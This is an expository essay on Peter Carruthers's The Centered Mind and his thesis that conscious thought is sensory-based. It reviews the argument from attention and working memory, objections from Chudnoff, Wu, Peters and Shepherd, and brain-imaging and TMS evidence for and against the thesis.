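# Peter Carruthers's The Centered Mind and the claim that conscious thought is sensory-based

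## What the book claims about conscious thought

*The Centered Mind* (2015) is a book by Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland who draws heavily on psychology and neuroscience. It is about the stream of consciousness, meaning the perceptions, memories, mental pictures and inner speech that fill a waking mind. Carruthers argues that everything in this stream has a sensory basis, and that beliefs, goals and decisions shape it but never appear in it.

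Carruthers rejects two parts of the common-sense account of reflection. The first, which matters more to the book, is that we reason consciously with our goals and preferences. The second is that we actively do some of our thinking, while some of it merely happens to us. The philosopher Elijah Chudnoff gives an everyday example in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A visitor to Berlin wants to reach the airport by public transport, and Google Maps offers two good routes. One is faster and involves less walking but has two changes, while the other is slower and has only one. The visitor finds changes stressful and cares more about avoiding stress than about time or walking, so they take the slower route. On the common-sense account, this goal and preference come to mind, and the visitor consciously uses them to choose. Weighing the routes is something the visitor does, whereas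 noticing that two of the options stand out on the screen is something that happens to them.

Philosophers call states such as beliefs, judgments, goals, intentions and decisions *propositional attitudes*, because each is a stance towards some content. For example, one person may believe that the train will be late, while another hopes that it will. Carruthers thinks that attitudes are real and *amodal*, meaning that they are not in the format of any sense. He argues at length against "sensorimotor" theories, according to which all thinking is built out of perception and movement.

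Carruthers uses "conscious" to mean *access-conscious*. A mental state is access-conscious when its content is available for reasoning, decision, memory and report. He writes very little in the book about what philosophers call *phenomenal consciousness*, which is what an experience is like for the person who has it.

### The claim and its exceptions

Carruthers summarized the thesis in a 2015 post for the Brains blog, *The sensory-based theory of conscious thinking*. He claimed that every access-conscious state owes its conscious status to some sensory component, from perception or imagination. The dependence is constitutive, meaning that the sensory component is part of what makes the state conscious and doesn't just trigger it.

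Carruthers claims that concepts can be conscious only when they are joined to a sensory representation, which he calls *binding*. When someone imagines a palm tree on a golden beach, the concepts *palm tree*, *golden* and *beach* are part of the image along with the colours and shapes, just as they would be part of the experience of seeing such a beach.

Carruthers believes that people have innate amodal concepts, so his view differs from the old empiricist doctrine that all our ideas come from the senses. He once remarked that "sensory-involving" might be a better label for it than "sensory-based". He also accepts that there is conscious thought in the everyday sense, despite the headline on Steve Ayan's interview with him, *There Is No Such Thing as Conscious Thought* (2019). People who say "I just had a thought" usually mean a bit of inner speech or a mental picture, and Carruthers told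 Ayan that these are conscious. He denies only that non-sensory judgments, decisions, intentions and goals are conscious.

Some attitudes escape the exclusion. In an earlier book, *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), Carruthers argued that we know our own attitudes only by interpreting ourselves, much as we interpret other people. Peters (2014) notes that Carruthers made two exceptions there. The first is for judgments embedded in perception, as when a person sees or hears something *as* a thing of some kind. For example, when a viewer sees the familiar duck-rabbit drawing as a rabbit, the concept *rabbit* is part of the visual experience, and in that sense the viewer consciously judges it to be one. The second is for emotions and desires that a person feels in a particular context. This would presumably include a pang of desire for the cake on the table but not a standing ambition to become a doctor.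 Carruthers made these exceptions to a thesis about self-knowledge, but they also fit the later thesis, since it concerns attitudes with no sensory component.

Carruthers denies that a concept or attitude can be conscious by itself. A reader of the blog post challenged this. The reader reported having aphantasia, an inability to form mental images, and having only inner speech as imagery. Yet the reader said that imagining the dragon Smaug still differed consciously from imagining the dragon Puff, and that the difference did not seem sensory. Carruthers replied that introspection is a poor guide, and that the sensory part of a conscious thought need not be very specific. Some minimally dragon-like imagery might be enough for the concept *Smaug* to attach to. The reply is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to test by asking people what they experience, because a sincere report of no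 imagery no longer counts for much against it.

### How the stream arises

Carruthers starts from the global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene developed. On this theory, information stays unconscious while it remains within the specialised areas that process it. It becomes conscious when it spreads to many brain systems at once, including those that form memories, produce emotional reactions, draw inferences and make decisions. This spread is called *global broadcasting*, and Carruthers equates it with access-consciousness.

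Broadcasting depends on attention. Beninger's dissertation, *A Philosophical Examination of Working Memory* (2019), describes the mechanism before criticising the theory. A network in the frontal and parietal lobes sends signals to *mid-level sensory areas*. In vision, these areas process colour, form, motion, spatial layout and faces. They lie beyond the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, and they feed the association areas, which store concepts. The attentional signals boost some groups of neurons and suppress their competitors, and the information the boosted neurons carry can then reach the rest of the brain. Carruthers holds that attention reaches only these mid-level areas, and much of his case rests on this premise.

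The same mechanisms can operate when there is nothing to look at. If a waiter takes away a coffee cup that someone is looking at, the person can keep the cup in mind for a while by continuing to attend to the visual representation of it. Doing this uses *working memory*, the limited system that sustains and manipulates information for current reasoning. Carruthers (2014), in *Evolution of Working Memory*, puts its capacity at three or four chunks of information.

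New contents can enter the stream in two ways. In the first, a concept serves as a cue. When a person is told to imagine a green dragon, or struggles to recall an acquaintance's face, the relevant concepts are already active. These concepts activate related representations in mid-level visual areas. Attention boosts those representations, and the brain broadcasts an image with the concepts bound into it.

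The second way begins with action. Whenever the brain issues a motor command, it also uses a copy to predict what the movement will feel, look and sound like. This prediction, or *forward model*, probably evolved for controlling movement, since the brain can compare it with the actual feedback to check whether the action is going to plan. In mental rehearsal, the brain makes the prediction but holds back the instructions to the muscles. A high jumper waiting to start can feel herself leap while standing still. Inner speech works the same way. A person prepares an utterance, suppresses the movements of the mouth and tongue, and attends to the predicted sound. The meaning comes with the sound, so the person seems to hear what the words mean.

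Binding is the least developed part of this account. When the blog's readers asked Carruthers how it works, he said he wished he knew. He distinguished two overlapping stages. The first is recognition, in which higher brain areas in effect test candidate concepts against the sensory activity until one, such as *cat*, explains it best. In the second, some further process ties that concept to the sensory representation. According to one popular proposal, the neurons encoding the concept begin to fire in time with those encoding the sight, so when attention boosts the sight, it also boosts the concept.

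The attention described so far is *top-down*: it follows a person's goals and decisions, and it puts things into working memory. According to Carruthers, a separate *bottom-up* network, which is always active and operates unconsciously, determines where that attention turns next. This network evaluates unattended sights and sounds, along with memories that the situation has stirred up, for relevance to the person's current goals and values. The items it rates most relevant can redirect top-down attention and so enter the stream. Carruthers explains mind-wandering this way in another post, *System 2 reasoning (and a word about mindwandering)*, where he compares it to strolling around a garden with no destination but still choosing, moment by moment, which way to turn. He concludes that even thoughts that seem to arrive unbidden result from unconscious decisions, and so are as active as deliberate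 ones.

Attitudes influence these choices. They are "active in the background", in the book's words (quoted by Chudnoff), and they motivate both the shifts of attention and the mental rehearsals. The visitor in Berlin may hear an inner sentence such as "I'd like to take public transport." That sentence is conscious, but it only stands in for the unconscious goal that helped produce it.

The book's last chapter is subtitled "The conscious mind as marionette" because unconscious judgments, goals and decisions control the images and sentences in the conscious stream. Carruthers likens only the conscious mind to a marionette, not the whole person, and the unconscious goals and judgments are the person's own. Conscious thoughts also influence unconscious processes, since whatever the brain broadcasts goes back to the systems responsible for inference, emotion and decision-making. "We are not simply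 puppets," Carruthers told Ayan, because conscious reflection does affect what people do. In his view, people can still act freely, which means acting on their own reasons, conscious or otherwise.

### Jane and the four cards

Deliberate reasoning looks like the hardest case for this theory. Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (*System 1*) from slow, reflective thinking (*System 2*). If people ever reason with conscious judgments, they should do so in System 2. Carruthers therefore works through an imaginary case in which a woman named Jane attempts the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle.

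Carruthers states the puzzle with the letters P and Q, but a common version is easier to follow. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. Jane has to say which cards she must turn over to find out whether this rule is true: if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

Jane reads the rule and looks at the cards. These perceptions are conscious, along with the concepts bound into them. Like most people, she has an immediate intuition that turning over the A is enough, but the process that produces it is unconscious. If she hears herself say "just the A" in her head, that sentence is conscious, but the judgment it expresses is not.

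Jane is reflective by habit, so she pauses. Meanwhile, the problem activates various items in her long-term memory. The bottom-up network evaluates these items, and they compete for attention or for rehearsal in inner speech. She is conscious only of the outcome, when she hears herself say that she took a logic course some years ago and ask what it taught her.

That question is now conscious, which means that her brain has broadcast it, and it sets off a second unconscious search of memory. The result might be a visual image of the truth table for "if P then Q", or a maxim from the course, which Jane repeats to herself: look for a case where the first part is true and the second part false. Either would be conscious.

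Jane can now see from what she already knows that she needs to turn over the A and the 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Nothing behind the K or the 4 could break it. Her background knowledge of logic never enters her stream of consciousness, and neither does her decision to turn over those two cards. She may, however, be conscious of saying "the A and the 7", or of seeing the 7 as a card to turn.

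Carruthers concludes that a sensory stream and a good deal of unconscious activity would be enough to explain reflective reasoning, without conscious attitudes. A defender of common sense could still say that Jane makes a conscious judgment when she sees the answer, and nothing in the example counts against this. But the example does remove one reason for believing in conscious attitudes, the idea that careful reasoning would be impossible without them.

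### Why abstract thought takes sensory form

If Carruthers is right, human thinking has an odd design. People think about God, arithmetic, the validity of arguments and the size of the universe, none of which they can see or hear, yet they can do so consciously only in words and images. By contrast, Carruthers wrote in 2015, designers who build artificial intelligence systems to reason about abstract matters use representations as amodal as the subject matter.

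Carruthers answers that the brain's basic architecture is inherited, and too deep-rooted to change just because a change would be useful. Similarly, if human life had come to depend on tasks that need three hands, nobody would expect a third arm to appear, because four limbs are too deep a feature of the mammalian body plan. All mammals have attentional networks that share an ancestry with ours, and birds have networks that partly share it. Every animal takes in far more information than it can use, so it has to select a little of it for fuller processing. Broadcasting the selected items lets the animal's various systems respond to the same thing at the same time. This single focus makes a mind "centered" in the sense of the book's title.

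Working memory then grew out of attention. A network that selected things for perception came to hold on to them when they passed out of sight, and later to recall them from memory. Behavioural studies give this history some support. In one, a macaque had to recall a sequence of positions after delays of roughly 4 to 11 seconds. It managed the first three and fell to chance on the fourth, a limit close to the human one. In another, horses could tell a bucket with two apples from one with three, but could not tell four from six. Carruthers cautions that the macaque may have helped itself by mentally rehearsing its movements, and that few researchers have tested animals and people in directly comparable ways.

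The evidence that humans share a working-memory system with other animals is therefore fair. The further claim that evolution could not have added an amodal workspace alongside the old one rests mostly on the analogy with limbs. The animal studies cannot settle this claim because they test memory for things the animals have seen.

Carruthers thinks that human reflection differs from that of other animals. Many species seem able to rehearse an action mentally and respond to the imagined result, but what they imagine is mostly perceptible, such as the water rising in a tube if they dropped stones into it. People have far more concepts to bind into their images. They can also rehearse speech, and they learn norms of reasoning from their culture, as Jane did in her logic course. They may also use working memory more than other animals do when they have no task, though Carruthers notes that no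 one has yet established this.

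## The argument from attention, and whether it follows

Evolution might explain why conscious thought takes sensory form, but it doesn't establish that it does. Carruthers's main argument for this starts from attention. Chudnoff reconstructs it in ten steps in his review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, and the essentials fit into seven:

1. A mental state is access-conscious only if the brain broadcasts it globally.
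2. The brain broadcasts a state only if attention targets it.
3. Attention works by boosting activity in mid-level sensory areas.
4. Reflection takes place in working memory and nowhere else, and working memory depends on attention.
5. So the mental states that take part in reflection depend on activity in mid-level sensory areas.
6. Propositional attitudes are amodal, so they do not depend on such activity.
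7. So propositional attitudes do not take part in reflection.

Carruthers does not claim to have proved the first four premises. In a 2015 blog post, *Attention conscious experience and working memory*, he called his case for them a series of inferences to the best explanation, which support a hypothesis by showing that it explains the known facts better than its rivals do.

The evidence for the first two premises comes mostly from research on perception. When people perceive something unconsciously, their sensory areas are active, and the brain may even process its meaning. For example, a word that someone does not consciously see can still speed up their response to a related word. Once attention targets this activity, the perception becomes conscious, and frontal and parietal areas become active together with the sensory ones. Carruthers concludes that nothing is conscious without attention.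 Some researchers object that people consciously perceive the gist of a scene, or its background, without attending to it. He replies that recent studies show this does require attention, but only a little.

The fourth premise rests on a further inference. Working memory appears to use the same attentional network as perception, so Carruthers proposes one mechanism for both. He admits that there might also be an amodal workspace in which attitudes are conscious, but he knows of no evidence for one and thinks that findings on intelligence and self-knowledge count against it.

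Chudnoff finds Carruthers's treatment of attention balanced and persuasive at first sight. He worries, among other things, that the studies of where attention acts all concern attention to sights and sounds, so attention to thoughts might work differently. Beninger goes further and cites some evidence that attention also affects areas outside the sensory ones. But Chudnoff objects mainly to the reasoning from these premises to the conclusion.

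### The gap between being conscious and being sensory

Chudnoff thinks that Carruthers overlooks the distinction between what a state needs in order to exist and what it needs in order to become conscious. A goal might need sensory activity only for the second. Similarly, a singer in a large hall may need a microphone for the back row to hear her, but her voice does not depend on it, and it is still her voice that they hear. The premises about attention show at most that a state's taking part in reflection depends on sensory areas, not that the state itself does. Amodal goals and judgments could therefore be conscious, provided that they had sensory help.

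Carruthers's summary in *The sensory-based theory of conscious thinking* fits the weaker claim, since it makes only the *conscious status* of a mental state depend on sensory components. If the concept *rain* can enter the stream of consciousness as part of an image, it is not obvious why the judgment that it will rain cannot. Carruthers needs a further reason to exclude judgments, and he thinks that nothing in the stream functions as a judgment or a decision. The argument from attention does not establish this further claim, so the exclusion of judgments depends on whether the claim is right.

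Chudnoff also doubts that the conclusion would refute common sense. Reflection is a process made up of events, so a goal, which is a lasting state, can take part in it only through some event that represents the goal. Carruthers accepts that such events occur, and the inner sentence "I'd like to take public transport" in the Berlin example is one. To reach his conclusion, he has to say that only an amodal event would count. It is unclear that ordinary people, or most philosophers, ever believed anything so specific.

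The philosopher Wayne Wu, in *Being in the Workspace, from a Neural Point of View*, found a related gap a year before the book came out. He was commenting on *On central cognition* (2014), an article in which Carruthers had already denied that goals, decisions, intentions or non-sensory judgments are ever active in a central workspace. Wu grants for the sake of argument that attentional signals go first to mid-level sensory areas. But those areas are connected to the areas that store concepts, and could pass the signals on to them. A person working on an abstract problem has to select a few relevant concepts from a vast number, and Wu counts this selection as attention too. The sensory areas might help activate the right concepts without supplying any of the information the person reasons with.

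Wu compares this with the theory of attention that the psychologist Donald Broadbent proposed in 1958, in which attention is a filter that lets relevant information through but adds none of its own. If sensory areas only filter information in this way during abstract thought, they will still be active whenever someone uses working memory, and damage to them could still impair performance. Brain scans that show sensory activity during working memory tasks therefore don't show whether Wu's alternative or Carruthers's theory is correct.

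To settle the matter, Wu said, neuroscientists would have to find where the brain stores amodal concepts and how those areas connect to the rest of the brain. They would then have to find out whether those areas contribute information to the task, and whether they ever do so without a sensory area also contributing some. He did not think the evidence answered these questions either way.

In *Attention conscious experience and working memory*, Carruthers argued that if the brain broadcast amodal attitudes, there should be an attentional network that boosts and suppresses activity in the front and inner parts of the temporal lobe, or in the prefrontal cortex. No one had found one. This is a fair point against attention acting directly on attitudes, but Wu's alternative requires no such network, because the signals travel through the sensory areas. However, Wu only described a possibility and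 offered no evidence that the brain works this way.

### The problem of binding

Wu also complained that Carruthers had not explained how a concept becomes bound to a sensory representation. Wu's best guess was that the brain activates both at once and that both then pass information to later stages of reasoning. When a person understands a spoken sentence, for instance, representations of its sound, grammar and meaning would all feed forward together. But this would give conceptual areas a direct role in reasoning, which Carruthers denies. Wu thought that unless Carruthers could give a different account of binding, Carruthers's opponents had the better one.

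Carruthers conceded in the comments on *The sensory-based theory of conscious thinking* that there is no fully worked-out theory of binding, for concepts or for anything else. The problem arises even in vision, where the brain processes an object's features in different regions but the person sees a single object.

The neural synchrony proposal that Carruthers mentioned does not answer Wu's objection. Neurons that encode the concept *cat* could fire in time with those that encode the sight of a cat and still send information of their own to the rest of the brain. Carruthers could accept this and insist that the concept always needs an accompanying sensory representation. That would preserve his claim that conscious thought is sensory-based, but it would not show that conscious thought excludes judgments and decisions.

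### Deciding and saying "I'll do it"

Carruthers's reason for excluding them is clearest for decisions. In an example from the philosopher Joshua Shepherd, a woman at work wonders whether to go home early, says "I'm leaving" in her head, and stands up. The inner sentence is conscious, and most people would say that it was her decision, or at least that she consciously made one as she said it. Shepherd's article, *The apparent illusion of conscious deciding*, dates from about 2012 and answers papers Carruthers published between 2007 and 2010.

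In those papers, Carruthers argued that a real decision has to be the last step in deliberation, so that the action follows without any more reasoning about what to do. He thinks "I'm leaving" does not meet this condition, because the woman must first come to believe, unconsciously, that she has decided to leave, and must also want to do what she has decided. She forms the intention that gets her out of the chair only after that. The inner sentence helps to cause the action, but the decision comes later and is unconscious.

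Carruthers says much the same about judgments. A judgment settles a question and is immediately available to guide action. A person can say "It will rain today" in inner speech without believing it, and go out without an umbrella. The words have the effects of a judgment only if the person's mind interprets them as expressing one.

*The Illusion of Conscious Thought* (2017), a later article by Carruthers, reaches the same conclusion from two rival theories of consciousness. The global workspace theory counts a state as conscious if the brain broadcasts it, while the higher-order theory counts it as conscious if the person is aware of being in it without having to interpret themselves. Carruthers argues that decisions and judgments are not conscious on either theory, because the brain does not broadcast them and people learn of them only by interpreting their own inner speech, imagery and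 behaviour.

Carruthers then has to explain why almost everyone believes otherwise. In his interview with Ayan, he traced the mistake to how we understand other people. If someone says "I want to help you," the listener has to work out whether the speaker is sincere or perhaps ironic. This would be much harder if the listener also had to ask whether the speaker had interpreted their own mind correctly. So we assume that people know their own minds, which is simpler and rarely causes trouble. We assume the same about ourselves, so our thoughts seem directly known to us. This explains how people could be wrong about having conscious decisions, but it is not evidence that they are wrong.

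### Replies on behalf of conscious attitudes

Carruthers had already used both theories of consciousness in *The Opacity of Mind*, and Peters replied to that version of the argument in 2014. Peters accepts for the sake of argument that we know our attitudes only by interpreting ourselves, but denies that this makes them unconscious. To know that she believes it is raining, a person must have the concept of belief and apply it to herself, but she needs to do neither for the belief to be available when she reasons or acts. The brain might therefore broadcast the belief even if the system that interprets minds cannot pick it up. Carruthers himself holds that this system evolved to use particular kinds of evidence, such as behaviour, speech and imagery.

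Peters makes a similar point about higher-order theories. A person could be aware of a belief merely as "that state", without classifying it as a belief, and so would not need to interpret themselves. Some versions of the theory also allow interpretation. David Rosenthal's, for example, requires only that the awareness not come from *conscious* inference. Carruthers objected that a person could then be in conscious pain just by unconsciously inferring it from their own behaviour, which he found very hard to accept.

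Peters's reply also weakens the argument from attention. Carruthers rejects an amodal workspace partly because it would give us direct knowledge of our attitudes, which we seem to lack. If Peters is right, attitudes could be conscious in such a workspace without our knowing them directly. Peters also cites experiments on reasoning as evidence for conscious attitudes.

Shepherd is more cautious, arguing only that Carruthers has not shown that people never decide consciously. He doubts that the extra belief and desire exist. On a leading account of intention, intending to do something already involves being set on doing it, so someone who has formed an intention needs no further desire to carry out their intentions. It would also be odd if the system that makes decisions had to get information about its own decisions from another system. Carruthers took the extra steps from a theory by the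 philosopher Keith Frankish. Shepherd points out that Frankish introduced them to explain plans for later, such as how people stick to them when tempted, but the woman who stands up at once has no such plan to maintain.

Shepherd thinks that there might still be conscious decisions even if the extra steps are real. He imagines someone on a couch who consciously agrees to a plan to get up in five seconds. This agreement raises to 0.9 the probability that their unconscious processes will form the intention to get up, and they then do so. Although the conscious agreement was not the last step, it seems to have controlled the outcome. If people turned out to work this way, Shepherd suggests, we could revise the concept of deciding so that a person decides consciously when they are conscious of the agreement that reliably starts the process.

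Carruthers can reject the revision, since he and many of his opponents hold that a decision happens when the intention forms. But his conclusion is then less dramatic than it sounds, because people would still consciously settle on plans and usually carry them out, and would be wrong only about which event in the sequence was the decision.

In his 2012 reply, Frankish treats System 2 reasoning as something people do intentionally, and proposes that its attitudes are "virtual", meaning that they consist partly of unconscious System 1 attitudes. On this view, saying "I'm leaving" could count as a System 2 decision because the woman unconsciously believes that she has committed herself and unconsciously wants to follow through. Carruthers concludes from the need for those two attitudes that there is no System 2 decision. Peters objects that Frankish's account relies on people having beliefs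 about their own attitudes, whereas many autistic children reason normally despite having trouble attributing beliefs to anyone. All three replies appeared before *The Centered Mind*, but they apply to it as far as it relies on the same claims.

### Whether a wandering mind is active

Carruthers also argues against the common-sense division between active and passive thinking. As Chudnoff reconstructs the argument, everything in the stream of consciousness is there because the person attends to it, and attending is an action, so everything in the stream is active. Carruthers thinks the apparent difference lies only in what people know about themselves. A thought feels like their own doing when they know why their attention moved, as when someone has asked them to imagine a dragon, and seems to come from nowhere when they don't.

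Chudnoff doubts that a thought is active merely because it results from an unconscious decision about where to direct attention. A further difficulty is that attending to a memory might be an action even if the memory came up by itself, just as turning to look at a passing car is an action even though the person didn't make the car pass.

Carruthers returned to the subject in *Explaining our Actions* (2025), a book about the limits of common-sense psychology. In *Mental actions*, a post about the book, he still holds that mind-wandering is active, but he distinguishes the whole episode from its parts. He now compares it to roaming an unfamiliar city, where the outing as a whole usually has no goal and is not an action, but each turn is. The walker can often say why they turned, perhaps because a shop sign caught their eye. A person whose thoughts have drifted to Nebraska may guess that a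 coming test on the US states is the reason, but this is an interpretation after the fact.

In the same post, Carruthers denies that decisions are actions. In 2010 he had described decisions as "acts of willing, or the events that create novel activated intentions". His example now is an experiment in which people watch moving dots and press one key if the overall motion is rightward and another if it is leftward. Neural activity builds up for each option, and the decision occurs when one of them reaches a threshold. Crossing the threshold takes almost no time, and the person does not control it, so Carruthers calls it "paradigmatically passive". A reader asked whether the brain makes all decisions this way. This is a good question because judging the direction of dots is very unlike deciding whether to change careers.

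The two claims are compatible, since an action can result from something that is not an action. But together they make Chudnoff's doubt harder to answer. If the decision to shift attention is both unconscious and passive, it is less clear why the resulting thought should count as something the person did.

In *How We Think*, a University of Copenhagen dissertation, Junker (2025) agrees that mind-wandering is often active, but for a different reason. He argues that the brain's executive control system, which keeps thought and behaviour in line with a person's goals, also guides wandering thoughts. When people in experiments are prompted to think about a future task, their minds later wander towards it. People with greater working-memory capacity also mind-wander more than others during easy tasks and less during hard ones, which suggests that they are regulating their mind-wandering.

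Junker reports that Carruthers regards shifts of attention as action-like but not full actions, because a cost-benefit calculation in one part of the brain, not the whole person, produces them. Junker replies that executive control coordinates many of a person's capacities at once, so what it guides is something the person does. But he does not think all mind-wandering is active, since regret may simply keep bringing someone's thoughts back to an embarrassing remark. Junker's view seems more plausible than Carruthers's view that every change in the stream is active, because it allows for the difference people notice between following a train of thought and being unable to stop one. Other philosophers reject even Junker's weaker claim. Zachary Irving, for example, argues that mind-wandering is unguided, because nothing pulls a person's attention back when it drifts.

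### What the reviewers concluded

Chudnoff ended his review "doubtful about Carruthers' main theses", but he admired the book. He called it a good example of a familiar genre, in which a philosopher uses science to overturn some piece of common sense, because Carruthers treats his opponents with respect and discusses the experiments in detail. Wu likewise praised the range of evidence in the 2014 article and called some of it suggestive. He thought much of the remaining uncertainty arose because neuroscientists did not yet know enough about what information each brain region carries, or how the regions interact, to decide the question.

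## Brain experiments for and against

The argument from attention draws on brain experiments about perception and working memory. But attempts to show that working memory depends on sensory areas have given conflicting results, and some experiments have found memories that seem to belong to no particular sense.

### Seen and unseen words

Researchers who study the global workspace often use *masking*. They flash a word for a few hundredths of a second and immediately follow it with a meaningless pattern, the mask, which prevents people from seeing the word. They then compare the brain's responses to the same word with and without the mask. Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, did this with ten epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Each word appeared for 29 milliseconds, and the patients judged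 its emotional tone. They did well with the unmasked words but no better than chance with the masked ones.

At first, masked and visible words produced similar activity in visual areas at the back of the brain. Clear differences appeared after about 150 milliseconds, as the response to masked words died away and the response to visible words grew and spread. Visible words affected 18 of the 19 recording sites in the frontal lobe, and masked words only 6. The effects of visible words lasted 378 milliseconds on average, compared with 60 for masked words, and activity in distant regions became more synchronised. *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (2007) describes another masking experiment, in which the activity that tracked whether people saw the stimulus began at around 270 milliseconds, in a network that spanned the frontal, parietal and temporal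 lobes.

These findings fit Carruthers's first premise, that a state is access-conscious only if the brain broadcasts it, but they are correlations. Gaillard and colleagues point out that a mask also degrades the visual signal, and that people can do the task only with words they see, so some of the extra activity might come from a clearer image or from doing the task. The experiments also compare one sensory content with another, so they cannot test whether the brain could broadcast a thought without sensory content.

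Research on *inattentional blindness* bears on the second premise, that broadcasting requires attention. In the best-known demonstration, published in 1999, the psychologists Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris had people watch a video and count basketball passes. About half of them failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking in plain view among the players. The obvious explanation is that they did not see the gorilla because they were attending to something else, but the experimenters asked about it only afterwards, so some viewers might have seen it briefly and forgotten.

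In 2025, a group of neuroscientists called the Cogitate Consortium published a test of the workspace theory and a rival, integrated information theory, in *Nature*. The study was an "adversarial collaboration", in which supporters of both theories agreed in advance what each one predicted. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at clearly visible images for varying lengths of time. As the workspace theory predicts, part of the frontal cortex carried information about what people were seeing and synchronised its activity with visual areas. But the frontal cortex carried little information about some features of the images, and the burst of activity that the theory predicted when an image disappeared was mostly absent. Integrated information theory also failed some of its tests.

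Carruthers could give up some of these detailed predictions and keep the idea of broadcasting. But his argument depends on having a reliable way to tell which contents the brain broadcasts, and the usual signs of broadcasting now look less reliable than they did in 2015.

### Remembered images in visual cortex

In 2015 Carruthers wrote that every brain-imaging study of working memory had found activity related to the remembered content in at least one sensory area. He thought this was significant because, if the brain had an amodal workspace, people could do many of the tasks by keeping a word, number or concept in it.

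In a much-cited experiment by Stephenie Harrison and Frank Tong (2009), people saw two striped patterns with different tilts and were then cued to remember one of them. Neither pattern was on the screen during the delay that followed, but a computer program could still identify the remembered tilt from activity in the visual areas V1 to V4 more than 80 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. *Multi-Voxel Decoding and the Topography of Maintained Information During Visual Working Memory* lists later studies that recovered remembered colours, directions of motion and kinds of object from visual areas. The information lies in the pattern of activity, since V1 as a whole does not become consistently more active during the delay, according to *Modulation of Activity in Human Visual Area V1 during Memory Masking*. *Working memory signals in early visual cortex* reports that the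 information is present even in people with weak mental imagery.

Decoding of this kind shows that a region contains information about the remembered item, but not that the brain uses that information to remember it. The psychologist Yaoda Xu argues that sensory areas would be a poor place to store memories, because new sights would overwrite them, and that the activity there is probably feedback from higher areas. Gayet replied that the evidence did not justify abandoning the traditional view that visual memory recruits sensory areas.

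There is also some doubt about which areas count as mid-level. In a passage from *On central cognition* that Beninger quotes, Carruthers excluded V1, the primary visual cortex. But when a reader of his blog asked in 2015 what a mid-level area was, he listed V1, V2, V3, the motion area MT and perhaps the fusiform gyrus, which helps people recognise objects and faces. If V1 is excluded, memory signals there are not direct evidence for his theory. These signals are well documented, and *Neuronal representation of visual working memory content* reports them in single V1 neurons of monkeys that had to remember a tilt for 1.6 seconds. However, Harrison and Tong also used V2, V3 and V4, so their result does not depend on whether V1 counts.

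A harder problem for Carruthers is that a memory in visual cortex may not be much like a picture. Duan and Curtis (2024), in *Visual working memories are abstractions of percepts*, tested this by showing people gratings that had the same tilt but different contrast patterns laid over them. While people look at the gratings, these patterns bias the brain activity from which researchers decode the tilt. If a memory were a preserved percept, it should keep this bias. Duan and Curtis concluded that it does not, because people remember an abstraction of what they saw.

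*A gradual transition toward categorical representations along the visual hierarchy* supports the same conclusion. It reports that the code for a remembered tilt becomes more categorical from earlier to later visual areas, while the code for a perceived tilt does not. The two tasks were not perfectly matched, since people attended to the contrast of the gratings they were looking at but to the tilt of the ones they were remembering. But the authors suspected that attending to tilt would have made the perceptual code more faithful and widened the difference.

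Carruthers can accommodate both findings, because he allows conscious imagery to be sketchy and to have concepts bound into it. But they weaken the inference from a memory's location in the brain to its format. If visual cortex can hold abstractions, activity there during a task does not by itself show that the person is using a visual image.

### Disrupting the sensory areas

Researchers have to interfere with sensory areas to find out whether they contribute to working memory. In *transcranial magnetic stimulation* (TMS), a coil against the head delivers a magnetic pulse that briefly disturbs the cortex beneath it. Carruthers claimed in 2015 that sensory activity plays a causal role in working memory, since TMS to sensory areas during the delay in a memory task makes people perform worse.

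Carruthers has cited an experiment on touch by Harris and colleagues (2002). As Bancroft, Hogeveen and colleagues (2014) describe it in *TMS-induced neural noise in sensory cortex interferes with short-term memory storage*, people felt two vibrations, 1.5 seconds apart, and said whether the second was faster or slower. A TMS pulse to the touch area that serves the hand made them less accurate if it came 300 or 600 milliseconds into the delay. Later pulses had no significant effect. Harris and colleagues concluded that the touch area briefly stores the memory.

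Bancroft and colleagues showed that TMS to a sensory area could impair a memory that the area does not hold. In their computer model, prefrontal cortex stores the speed of the vibration, and the touch area only sends it input. The model's memory cells add up all the input they receive. A pulse makes the touch area noisier, and this noise builds up in the memory until the second vibration arrives, so an early pulse does more damage than a late one. The model accounted for 78 per cent of the variation in the original results.

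The results for vision are less clear still. Phylactou, Shimi and Konstantinou (2023), in *Causal evidence for the role of the sensory visual cortex*, ran two preregistered experiments, with 36 and 28 people. Participants wore red-blue goggles, so that only one eye could see each striped patch, and had to remember its tilt for two seconds. They did worse when magnetic pulses went to the hemisphere on the same side as the seeing eye than when the pulses went to the other. In the second experiment, they also did worse with real pulses than with a sham coil. Phylactou and colleagues took this as evidence that visual cortex helps to maintain the memory.

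But their comparison of hemispheres rested on a mistake about anatomy, as Grassi, Bannert and Bartels (2024) explained in *The causal involvement of the visual cortex in visual working memory*. Each eye sends signals to both hemispheres, so pulses on either side should have interfered equally. When Grassi and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found the same difference between the two sides in the sham trials, which had no real pulses. The difference disappeared once they subtracted the sham results from the real ones.

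The remaining finding is that people did worse with real pulses than with sham ones. Grassi and colleagues accept that comparison as valid, but they suggest that the real pulses, which were strong enough to make people see flashes of light, might simply have distracted them.

Other experiments are inconclusive. In *The impact of early visual cortex transcranial magnetic stimulation*, Rademaker, van de Ven and colleagues (2017) asked people to remember four tilted gratings in different parts of the visual field. They aimed magnetic pulses at the part of visual cortex that represented one of the gratings, and people then recalled that grating *more* accurately than the others. Because the effect was specific to one location, it suggests that visual cortex has some role, but it is not the disruption that Carruthers described.

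Phylactou and colleagues had earlier combined the results of many TMS studies and found a substantial effect, but their main analysis ignored whether the pulses helped or harmed memory. *The oblique effect in visual working memory is enhanced by distraction* points out that when they took this into account, there was no overall effect. *Advancing working memory research through cortico-cortical transcranial magnetic stimulation* suggests that the results may conflict partly because pulses to visual cortex also affect the regions connected to it.

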